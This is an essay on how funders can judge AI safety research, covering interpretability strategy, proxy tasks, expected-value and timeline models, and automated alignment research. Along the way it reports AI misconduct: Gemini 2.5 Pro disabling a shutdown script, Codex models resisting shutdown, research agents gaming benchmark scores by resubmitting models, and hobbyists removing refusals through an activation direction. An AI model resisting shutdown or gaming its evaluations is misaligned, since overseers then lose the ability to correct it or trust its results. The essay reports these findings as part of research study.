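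Two essays in spring 2025 widened the disagreement. In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and he wanted companies to put more people and money into interpretability immediately. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei thought researchers were close to completing the early steps of the chain and that the greatest danger was finishing too late.

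Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the early steps would fail however much time researchers had. He and Laura Hiscott argued in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" that a model that fills a terabyte is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They wanted AI researchers to start from high-level patterns in a network and work down only where necessary, much as scientists predict the weather without following molecules. Hendrycks had helped to develop methods of that kind, so he was not a neutral judge. But his argument doesn't depend on those methods working, and the group-operation studies give it some support.

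### The turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) proposes starting from a theory of change and choosing an intermediate goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Because nobody can experiment on future models, researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the future problem. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail.

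The team's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that the change to the model's activations might itself have introduced the bad behaviour, although they don't believe it did.

In another example, the researchers didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would cause it to shut down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This is the kind of case Segerie had in mind, since a cheap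 method answered a question that might have seemed to call for interpretability.

The team changed course partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent months making them reconstruct a model's activations more accurately without knowing how much accuracy any practical use would require. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that extremely capable AI arrives in two to five. It still considers complete reverse-engineering worth pursuing as one bet among several, and its members disagree about how much purely curiosity-driven work the field needs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in the pragmatic style.

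The team's method still lets researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally two weeks, in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way. They then look for a proxy task to check whether they have found anything real. If they can't find such a task, the team recommends at most one extension before they move on.

### The case for understanding first

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nobody could have stated in advance a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out their theories, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. He had made a similar objection to Segerie's critique in 2023.

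Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a funder, for the same reason that successful drugs and weapons are. People remember the curious researchers whose questions led somewhere and forget most of the others. Ngo's argument also applies to every project without a stated use, so it can't help a funder choose between them. But it does show that strictly requiring a theory of change would have excluded some of the most valuable research ever done.

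Ngo also disagrees with the pragmatic approach about something more fundamental than prediction. He distinguishes scientific work, which would let people know in advance that a safety method will hold, from engineering fixes, which might work, but only with luck. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Their main disagreement is whether partial measures can be expected to reduce the risk substantially. A funder who agrees with Shah has good reason to pay for work on proxy tasks, while one who agrees with Ngo will be unsure whether many of them help.

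In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends complete reverse-engineering on more practical grounds. Gao compares complete reverse-engineering to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch a program run. Programmers who rely on print statements learn a little from each run, while those with a debugger often find at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models. Developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will still work on those future systems.

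Gao argues that ambitious work can have measurable goals too. In one test, researchers replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation and check whether the model still performs as well. In another, they disable everything outside the circuit, the small set of components that is supposed to produce a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually tighten them.

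There has been progress by these measures. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes certain sentences with the right name. The circuit they found included more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. The comparison is less impressive because the group used new models that it had trained to be easy to interpret. Gao thinks the technique could be extended to existing models.

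One commenter on Gao's post argued that nobody can fully understand a large model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer a single question, an auditor has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model. If ambitious researchers settle for more reliable answers instead of full understanding, the commenter added, it is unclear how their work differs from pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter argued that the two do differ, because a model may learn to hide whatever produces a signal if developers keep using that signal to correct it. Someone who understands the fault can repair its cause, so ambitious interpretability may remain useful for longer if it arrives in time.

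A 2026 essay, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, claims that work on proxy tasks will displace work on understanding models, even where researchers want both. It argues that looking inside a model takes extra work, but the pragmatic approach compares the results with those of methods that skip this work. Projects therefore continue if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The essay uses the natural language autoencoder as its example because nobody can trace its descriptions back to a particular part of the activations.

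This objection is strongest when the proxy task rewards only a change in behaviour. But Nanda, Engels and colleagues also count predictions as proxy tasks, and those can measure understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives users could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. The incentive problem raised in the essay remains, because a funder can compare benchmark scores more easily than it can judge whether a prediction was surprising.

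### When a proxy task predicts later usefulness

Proxies have a long history of failing in medicine. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, took patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. For two of the drugs, 63 of 755 treated patients died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. These two drugs suppressed irregular beats but did harm that measuring those beats didn't reveal.

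A funder should learn less from a method's success on a proxy task when useless methods often succeed too. Suppose 10% of new methods will prove useful on future models, and 80% of those pass the proxy task. If 40% of the useless methods also pass, a method that passes has an 18% chance of being useful. If only 10% of the useless methods pass a harder task, while 80% of the useful ones still do, the chance rises to 47%. Nobody knows these rates for AI safety, because no one has tracked a large set of proxy tasks to see which successes carried over to later models.

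Individual cases show how a proxy can mislead. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector might catch only models that openly consider lying in their written reasoning. Such a detector could do perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception. They also see a weakness in the experiment where teams searched for a hidden objective that Anthropic had trained into a model. The teams' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task amounted to a clever text search. When Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried the clarified shutdown prompt on other models, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation that worked for Gemini did not fully apply even to other models of the same period.

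The probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect misuse are a more encouraging example. The team correctly identified a promising method from its experiment, but the result was a poor guide to how much work remained, since the team then had to redesign the probes for longer conversations. It probably helped that the proxy task closely resembled the eventual use. A test for deception by a much more capable model can't resemble its eventual use nearly as closely.

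A proxy result deserves more weight if the method beat simple alternatives, worked on a model the researchers had not used to develop it, and held up when someone else tried to break it.

### When curiosity-led work has failed

If supporters of a research line can always say that its use is further in the future, no result will count against it. A lack of applications is informative only if applications should have appeared by now. Suppose a funder gives a research line an even chance of ever being useful. If a useful line has a 20% chance each year of producing its first application, five years without one should lower the funder's estimate from 50% to about 25%. If the yearly chance is only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Supporters who expect a long wait can fairly ask for patience, but they then need to offer some other sign of progress.

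Gao's tests offer such a sign for ambitious interpretability. If, after several more years, scores on the strictest tests were still zero and explanations remained short only in small, specially trained models, that would be strong evidence against the approach. If independent teams kept finding different explanations for the same network, as they did for group operations, that would also be a bad sign. None of these results would prove that full understanding is impossible, but together they would justify moving money elsewhere.

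A single project is harder to judge, and a short deadline can stop a good one. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. After a month or two of trying things without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. This suggested a practical test of whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the work before they found the direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think Lindsey's team can be given more freedom than most because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. Most grant applicants lack these advantages.

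### What to ask an applicant who can't name a use

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. That standard is too strict for funding early work, but a funder can still ask applicants who might do something differently if the project succeeded completely. An applicant could reply that developers might choose training data differently if they knew how models acquire aims. The answer doesn't have to include a product or a date, but an applicant who can't think of anyone probably hasn't considered the problem the funder is trying to solve.

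The funder can also ask for a prediction that might prove false. An applicant studying how models represent their own aims might predict that altering a particular representation will change behaviour on tasks that were not used to find it. The prediction should concern what the model does, because a claim that a feature "looks meaningful" is too hard to refute. The applicant can make the prediction after a period of free exploration, provided they agree at the start when that period ends and who outside the project will look at the results. Lindsey's example suggests allowing a few months for exploration.

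Alignment theorists often have nothing to measure, but they can say which assumptions about real systems their argument needs and what discovery would make them change direction. Research on debate produced such a discovery when it found that a dishonest debater can hide an error in a very long argument. This showed that the original hope for debate needed further assumptions, and a funder could have recognised its importance without waiting for anyone to use debate.

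A funder will learn more by asking applicants which step in their theory of change they consider weakest, and getting an estimate of it from someone who doesn't need the grant, than by asking applicants for the probability of each step. Applicants have the same reason to be optimistic as the aircraft companies that promised too much to the American military, and small increases compound. Raising each of six steps from 50% to 60% roughly triples the final figure.

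## Estimating the value of research before it has results

A funder can use a theory of change to lay out the steps between a grant and a benefit, but needs an estimate of expected value to judge whether the benefit is worth the money. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

### The terms of the estimate

For a research grant, the expected value *V* is

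*V* = *p*(success) × *p*(adoption) × *p*(in time) × *B* × *c* − *H*

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. *B* is the benefit if developers use the result in time, *c* is the share of that benefit due to the grant, and *H* is the expected harm. The funder compares *V* with the cost of the grant and with the value of spending the same money elsewhere.

Suppose a funder is considering $2 million for a probe that detects sabotage by AI agents. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

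| Term | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that developers adopt the probe | 30% | 6% |
| Chance that it arrives in time | 50% | 3% |
| Benefit if all three happen | $10 billion | $300 million |
| Share due to the grant | 40% | $120 million |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $100 million |

The benefit is $10 billion if a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and the probe would lower its probability by one in 10,000. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations would put the cost much higher.

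Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction after an AI takeover. A planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal even if extinction were unlikely, and might choose not to build AI that could take over. The planner would accept the gamble only if there were no limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives, and even then would pay a lot to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on alignment research. But their calculation gives the value of reducing the risk, not how much research reduces it, which nobody has measured.

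The share *c* is zero if another funder would have paid for the same work at the same time. Often the work would have happened anyway, but later. Suppose the grant brings the probe forward by a year. The grant then makes a difference only if dangerous systems come into wide use during that year, after the funded probe is ready but before the unfunded one would have been. If the chance of that is 20%, and the funded probe has a 50% chance of being in time, *c* is 20% / 50% = 40%.

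The $20 million estimate of harm assumes a 0.2% chance that the grant raises the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000, for instance because a faulty probe leads a developer to release a dangerous model. The grant has a 1.2% chance of causing the benefit. If the harm were equally likely, the grant would be worth nothing, however bad the catastrophe, because a larger estimate of what is at stake would increase the expected harm and the expected benefit equally.

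### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The chance of success is especially hard to estimate for a whole research line, because funders may not know whether it needs $20 million or $2 billion. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for such problems. In this model, a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. It is solved when total spending reaches *D*, and spending less achieves nothing.

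A funder who doesn't know even the rough size of *D* can treat it as log-uniform, which means that every doubling of total spending is equally likely to bring the solution. *D* is then as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. If *x* is the least the solution could cost and *y* the most, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

*P* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

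If *z* has already gone by without success, the funder can rule out every difficulty below *z*. The chance that a further amount *d* will succeed is then

*P* = ln((*z* + *d*)/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

Suppose the total funding required for success lies between $10 million and $10 billion, and before any money is spent, each doubling of funding within that range has a 10% chance of success. If the first $100 million fails, another $100 million doubles the total and has about a 15% chance of success (ln 2 / ln 100). If the first $1 billion fails, another $100 million adds only a tenth to the total and has about a 4% chance (ln 1.1 / ln 10).

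The chance that the next doubling of spending succeeds rises from 15% after $100 million has been spent without success to 30% after $1 billion and 100% after $5 billion. Failure should not make a funder this confident, and it does so here only because a solution is certain by the model's upper limit of $10 billion.

One remedy is to include a probability that no affordable amount of funding will produce a solution. Anyone who accepts Großmann's argument that alignment has no general solution should set that probability high for research lines that seek one. If a funder starts at 30%, $1 billion spent without success should raise the probability to 56%.

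Another remedy is to use a Pareto distribution, which puts no upper limit on difficulty. After *z* dollars have been spent without success, the chance that one more dollar brings success is α/*z*, where a larger α makes very high difficulties less likely. If α is 0.2, each doubling of total spending has a 13% chance of success, no matter how many earlier doublings have failed.

| Assumption about the total required | Next $100M, after $100M has failed | Next $100M, after $1B has failed |
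|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from $10M to $10B | 15% | 4% |
| Log-uniform from $10M to $100B | 10% | 2% |
| Log-uniform from $10M to $10B, with a 30% chance that it is never enough | 9% | 2% |
| Pareto with α = 0.2 | 13% | 2% |

The choice among these assumptions changes the answer by about a factor of two. It is harder to show that any of them suits research. In a discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why problem difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt offered a log-uniform distribution as a convenient approximation for when we know very little about a problem's difficulty, so that no tenfold range holds more than about 30% of the probability. The example here is borderline because it puts a third of the probability in each tenfold range.

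The approximation also fails when people know something definite about part of the problem. If every method for controlling AI needs $500 million of testing on large models, the probability of success is zero for any smaller sum. If a slow method will certainly work for $5 billion, the probability should jump at that figure.

For alignment, the assumption of a single threshold may be the weakest part of the model. A probe that catches half of all sabotage has some value, even though it doesn't fully solve the problem. Updating after failure also requires people to recognise success. A probe can succeed on staged examples but miss real sabotage, so a funder may stop funding the work too early as well as too late.

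### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many people who compare charitable causes score them on three factors. Importance is the benefit from solving a given share of the problem, tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar provides. Multiplying the three factors gives the benefit per dollar.

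Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, arrived at almost the same product from the model of unknown difficulty. If *B* is now the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, another dollar of research is worth *kB*/*z*. The benefit *B* corresponds to importance and 1/*z* to neglectedness. Tractability is

*k* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Here *p* is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y*. If *p* is 100% and *y* is ten times what people have already spent, *k* is 0.43. If *y* is a million times what they have already spent, *k* is 0.07. So if the problem were 100,000 times as hard, another dollar would lose only five-sixths of its value.

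*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* similarly argues that tractability varies by a factor closer to 100 or 1,000 among problems that people bother to analyse, rather than the 10,000 possible in a widely used scoring guide. But *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the three-factor product is true by definition and so doesn't predict future returns. Predicting that each doubling of resources does equal good also requires assuming that tractability stays the same as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt also noted two exceptions: *p* is close to zero if the problem is probably impossible, and the model doesn't apply to current spending if nobody could solve the problem soon, as with sending people to other stars.

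Cotton-Barratt's example was nuclear fusion. If the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, another dollar brings the solution forward by one five-billionth of a year. If a year of fusion is worth $1 trillion, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, the expected benefit is (0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × ln 100), or about $22 per dollar.

A fusion reactor, like a heart drug, is still useful if it arrives late, so the formula for the value of fusion research doesn't need a deadline. It also has no term for adoption, on the assumption that people will use a working reactor. The formula for alignment research needs the extra terms for adoption, timing and harm.

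### Research with a deadline

The time lag between a result and its first use varies widely. A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe such lags, because it allows a few to be very long and none to be negative. With a log standard deviation of 0.69, about two-thirds of lags fall between half the median and twice the median. If *m* is the median and *t* is the time left, then

*P*(used in time) = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 0.69)

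where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose a result has to be in use within five years. If the median delay is 17 years, the average often quoted for medicine, then ln(5/17) / 0.69 is −1.77, and the chance of meeting that deadline is about 4%. If the median is four years, a little less than learning from human preferences took to reach a commercial product, the chance is about 63%.

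| Time left | Median lag of 17 years | Median lag of 4 years | Median lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 years | 4% | 63% | 91% |
| 10 years | 22% | 91% | 99% |
| 24 years | 69% | 99% | Over 99% |

These chances apply to a result that already exists. A grant that needs three years to produce one leaves only two of the five.

### How much time is left?

Forecasters disagree by more than a factor of ten about how much time is left before artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lee (2026) compared two forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to score them. The *State of AI Report 2026*, from an investment firm, predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. The median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects AGI in 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform top professionals at 90% of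 non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

Definitions account for some of the gap. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses an earlier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In an August update, the group shortened its timelines slightly again.

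Many people who work closely with AI expect highly capable AI soon. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he had shortened his estimate to two or three years. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) put the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

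Recent experience gives some reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Most forecasts, including Todd's own, underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But faster progress than expected over 18 months doesn't show when AI will pass a much more demanding test.

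Developers could put dangerous systems into wide use before or after a system meets someone's definition of AGI, so none of these milestones is exactly the deadline for safety research. A funder should therefore average over several deadlines instead of choosing one. If deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 24 years are equally likely, research with a median lag of four years has a 67% chance of being in time. With a median lag of 17 years, the chance is 24%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 24-year case, so funding slow research is useful mainly if AI develops slowly.

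Early deadlines may also deserve extra weight. If a dangerous system arrives in three years, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so one more project adds more. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt added that people have more influence over near-term scenarios because they can better judge what those will look like. This argument is weaker if the deadline is so close that no new project can finish.

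Mowshowitz objects equally to plans that can't be finished by a 2027 deadline and to plans that fail if AI takes longer. A single grant can rarely avoid both problems, but a funder can avoid them across its whole budget.

### Can AI shorten the lag?

If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, a project that now takes years might take weeks. Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, relies heavily on this possibility. In its founding announcement, Resolution argues that theory makes more automation possible because it helps people judge which automated work is real progress. Geoffrey Irving, its co-founder, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that theory may be easier to automate than experiments. Computers can check proofs, which gives developers a clear signal of success when they train AI to write them. Irving expects superintelligence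 in two to three years, which would leave little time for slower research.

Checking a proof doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also acknowledges that its proofs will concern simplified models, so they can't give full confidence about a real system. It says that automation may not work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

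The best results so far come from problems where attempts can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from them.

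On all ten failures, the best method improved the small model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

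The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the people had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not improve it after testing. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it. Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips they used for training, while one person's eight hours would cost $1,200.

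Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported as successes came from cheating, but they warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection could cheat more successfully. They limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure.

AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to AI models, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

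Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems as human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. However, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different company's model.

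The main agents in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the model. Newer models may do better at open-ended work, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still played a pivotal role when agents designed benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction. Building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people do, so they would need to have aligned that system before handing over the research. This objection doesn't apply to using AI for part of the research, as long as people can check the results.

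### Fund now or wait?

If AI will soon make research much cheaper, a funder could save the money and buy more research later. Suppose a result must be in use within five years, and the median lag from funding to use is four years. Waiting two years lowers the chance that the result is used in time from 63% to 34%, so waiting is better only if each dollar then buys almost twice as many successful results.

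For failures with good benchmarks, the costs in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that the saving could be much larger. If automation also cut the median lag to two years, research started after the wait would have a 72% chance of being in time, a better chance than if it started now. But the same tools can speed up capability research. If they brought the deadline forward by one year, the chance would fall to 50%, and the case for waiting would again depend on research becoming cheaper.

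Automation may also leave much of the lag unchanged. If developing a method takes two of the four years, and testing it in large systems and persuading companies to adopt it takes the other two, making development ten times as fast reduces the total only to 2.2 years. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment will take longer. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure.

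Waiting to fund research makes most sense when AI will soon be able to do the work cheaply and people can check it, such as searching for training methods that improve a known score. Automated researchers will need people to identify new failures and build tests for them, so a funder has good reason to pay for identifying failures and building tests now.

### A model of who gives up computing power

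Safety research on the most capable models also needs computing power (compute), which grants can't easily buy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a regulator might make an AI company provide more compute for this research. In the model, the company starts by putting 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. It then takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best experts.

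During that period, the chance of losing control of AI in any month depends on how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving, and a stock of safety knowledge *S*:

risk per month = [*h* + *k* × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating systems at the current level and *k* the danger of each further advance. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later risk. If the safety share of compute is *s*, knowledge grows each month by

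0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/5%))

At the starting share of 5%, half of the learning therefore happens without any dedicated compute. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan assumed a 75% probability of catastrophe if nothing changes. If customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the company spends the freed compute on safety early, the probability falls to 51%. With a starting probability of 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases the total risk, added up month by month, falls by about half. Early work is especially valuable because the knowledge it produces protects against all later risks.

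The compute could also come from capability research. This gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it prolongs the danger at each level and delays better services for customers. In the main example, customers are the better source if they will receive more than 63.5% of the compute once capability research ends. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. The better source also depends on how the company initially divides its compute between uses. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a share that high, capability research becomes the better source.

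The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. Gan based the productivity of safety research on the same example, choosing 0.086 to fit the group's judgement that safer development could cut the risk to 40%. Gan interpreted this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. The result that more safety compute halves the risk therefore depends on assuming that safety research works well. The model is more useful for comparing sources of compute than for predicting how much risk a grant will remove.

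### How far the estimate moves

A tenfold change matters much more for some inputs than for others. The table uses the examples above and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Tenfold change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most the solution could cost, after $100M has failed | $10B to $100B | Chance of success from the next $100M falls from 15% to 10% |
| Spending that has already failed | $100M to $1B | The same chance falls from 15% to 4% |
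| Time left, with a median lag of 4 years | 20 years to 2 | Chance of use in time falls from 99% to 16% |
| Median lag, with 5 years left | 2 years to 20 | Chance of use in time falls from 91% to 2% |
| Benefit of the probe | $10B to $1B | Grant's value falls from $100M to −$8M |
| Expected harm from the probe | $20M to $200M | Grant's value falls from $100M to −$80M |

A funder can be very wrong about the maximum cost of a solution and still get a usable answer. The time lag deserves much more attention, because a tenfold error in it can change the estimated chance that the research is used in time by a factor of about forty. Expected harm can change whether the grant is worth making, and people enthusiastic about a project may not estimate it.

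Several inputs are usually wrong at once. Suppose each of the four percentages in the probe example could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and the benefit by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the $120 million benefit before harm could plausibly be anywhere from about $8 million to $1.8 billion. If the same optimistic applicant supplied all five numbers, the errors would all inflate the estimate, and the true value could be below $8 million.

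It would be a mistake to rank this grant above another because its estimated value is $100 million and the other's is $80 million. The estimate can still show what the funder would have to believe to justify the grant. With the other inputs unchanged, the probe's benefits cover its $2 million cost and $20 million of expected harm if using it would lower the probability of catastrophe by about one in 55,000. Experts may be able to judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible, even if none would defend a figure of one in 10,000.

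Comparisons are also easier when two projects aim at the same benefit. Suppose two teams propose different probes to detect the same kind of sabotage. The value of preventing a catastrophe is the same for both, so the funder can compare their benefits using the chances of success, adoption and timely use, and what would happen without each grant. If one team has agreed on a trial with a developer, the funder can ask that developer what result would lead it to use the probe.

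## When safety research also makes AI more capable

The estimate for the sabotage probe included possible harm from a faulty probe, but safety research can also do harm when it works perfectly. The main worry is capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more capable.

### How successful research can do harm

The most familiar way safety research can advance capabilities is by improving products. A model that does what customers ask is easier to sell, and the company can spend the revenue on training a more capable one.

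Safety research can also speed up other research. In 2022 Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a study of induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to help design H3, a model meant to process long texts with less computation than a transformer.

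Research can also do harm by lowering the risk a company perceives enough that it releases a model it would otherwise have withheld. Suppose a company will release a model if it puts the chance of disaster below 1%, although the public would accept no more than 0.1%. If research cuts the risk from 2% to 0.8%, the company releases the model, and the public faces a 0.8% risk instead of none. But if the company would have released the model at 2% anyway, the same research cuts the public's risk by more than half.

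Finally, research meant to make models safer may also help people misuse them. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues, working in the MATS training programme, found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Hobbyists soon used the finding to remove refusals from models that anyone can download.

### Did learning from human preferences speed up AI?

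Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most contested case. Critics say it turned language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and so helped start a race between companies. Paul Christiano, who led the original 2017 paper, responded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after the release of ChatGPT.

Christiano recalled that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. He wanted to get this simple method working so that people would study its deeper flaws, such as the difficulty of judging actions whose consequences people can't foresee. Debate also needs a system that can learn from expensive judgements. Once a method works, researchers can also use it to produce realistic failures to study.

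He doubted that the work had sped up AI much. He argued that companies could have trained chatbots nearly as well by having them imitate good answers, and would have adopted preference learning once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" was that his own work on preference learning and early language models at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that holding the method back would have gained little time, because investment would have jumped once people noticed how capable the models already were.

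In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to preference learning. Christiano gave more credit to the free, simple chat interface and to the public's surprise at what language models could already do. He accepted that $10 billion, or 2–5% of all investment in AI, was plausible. He thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer, partly because the release had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so preference learning accounts for only part of either.

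The evidence on this question is poor. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate its highest-rated answers and a later one with full preference learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only a modest improvement, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in February 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. But he was relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without preference learning. A third commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since earlier models without preference learning didn't repeat themselves the way Bing did.

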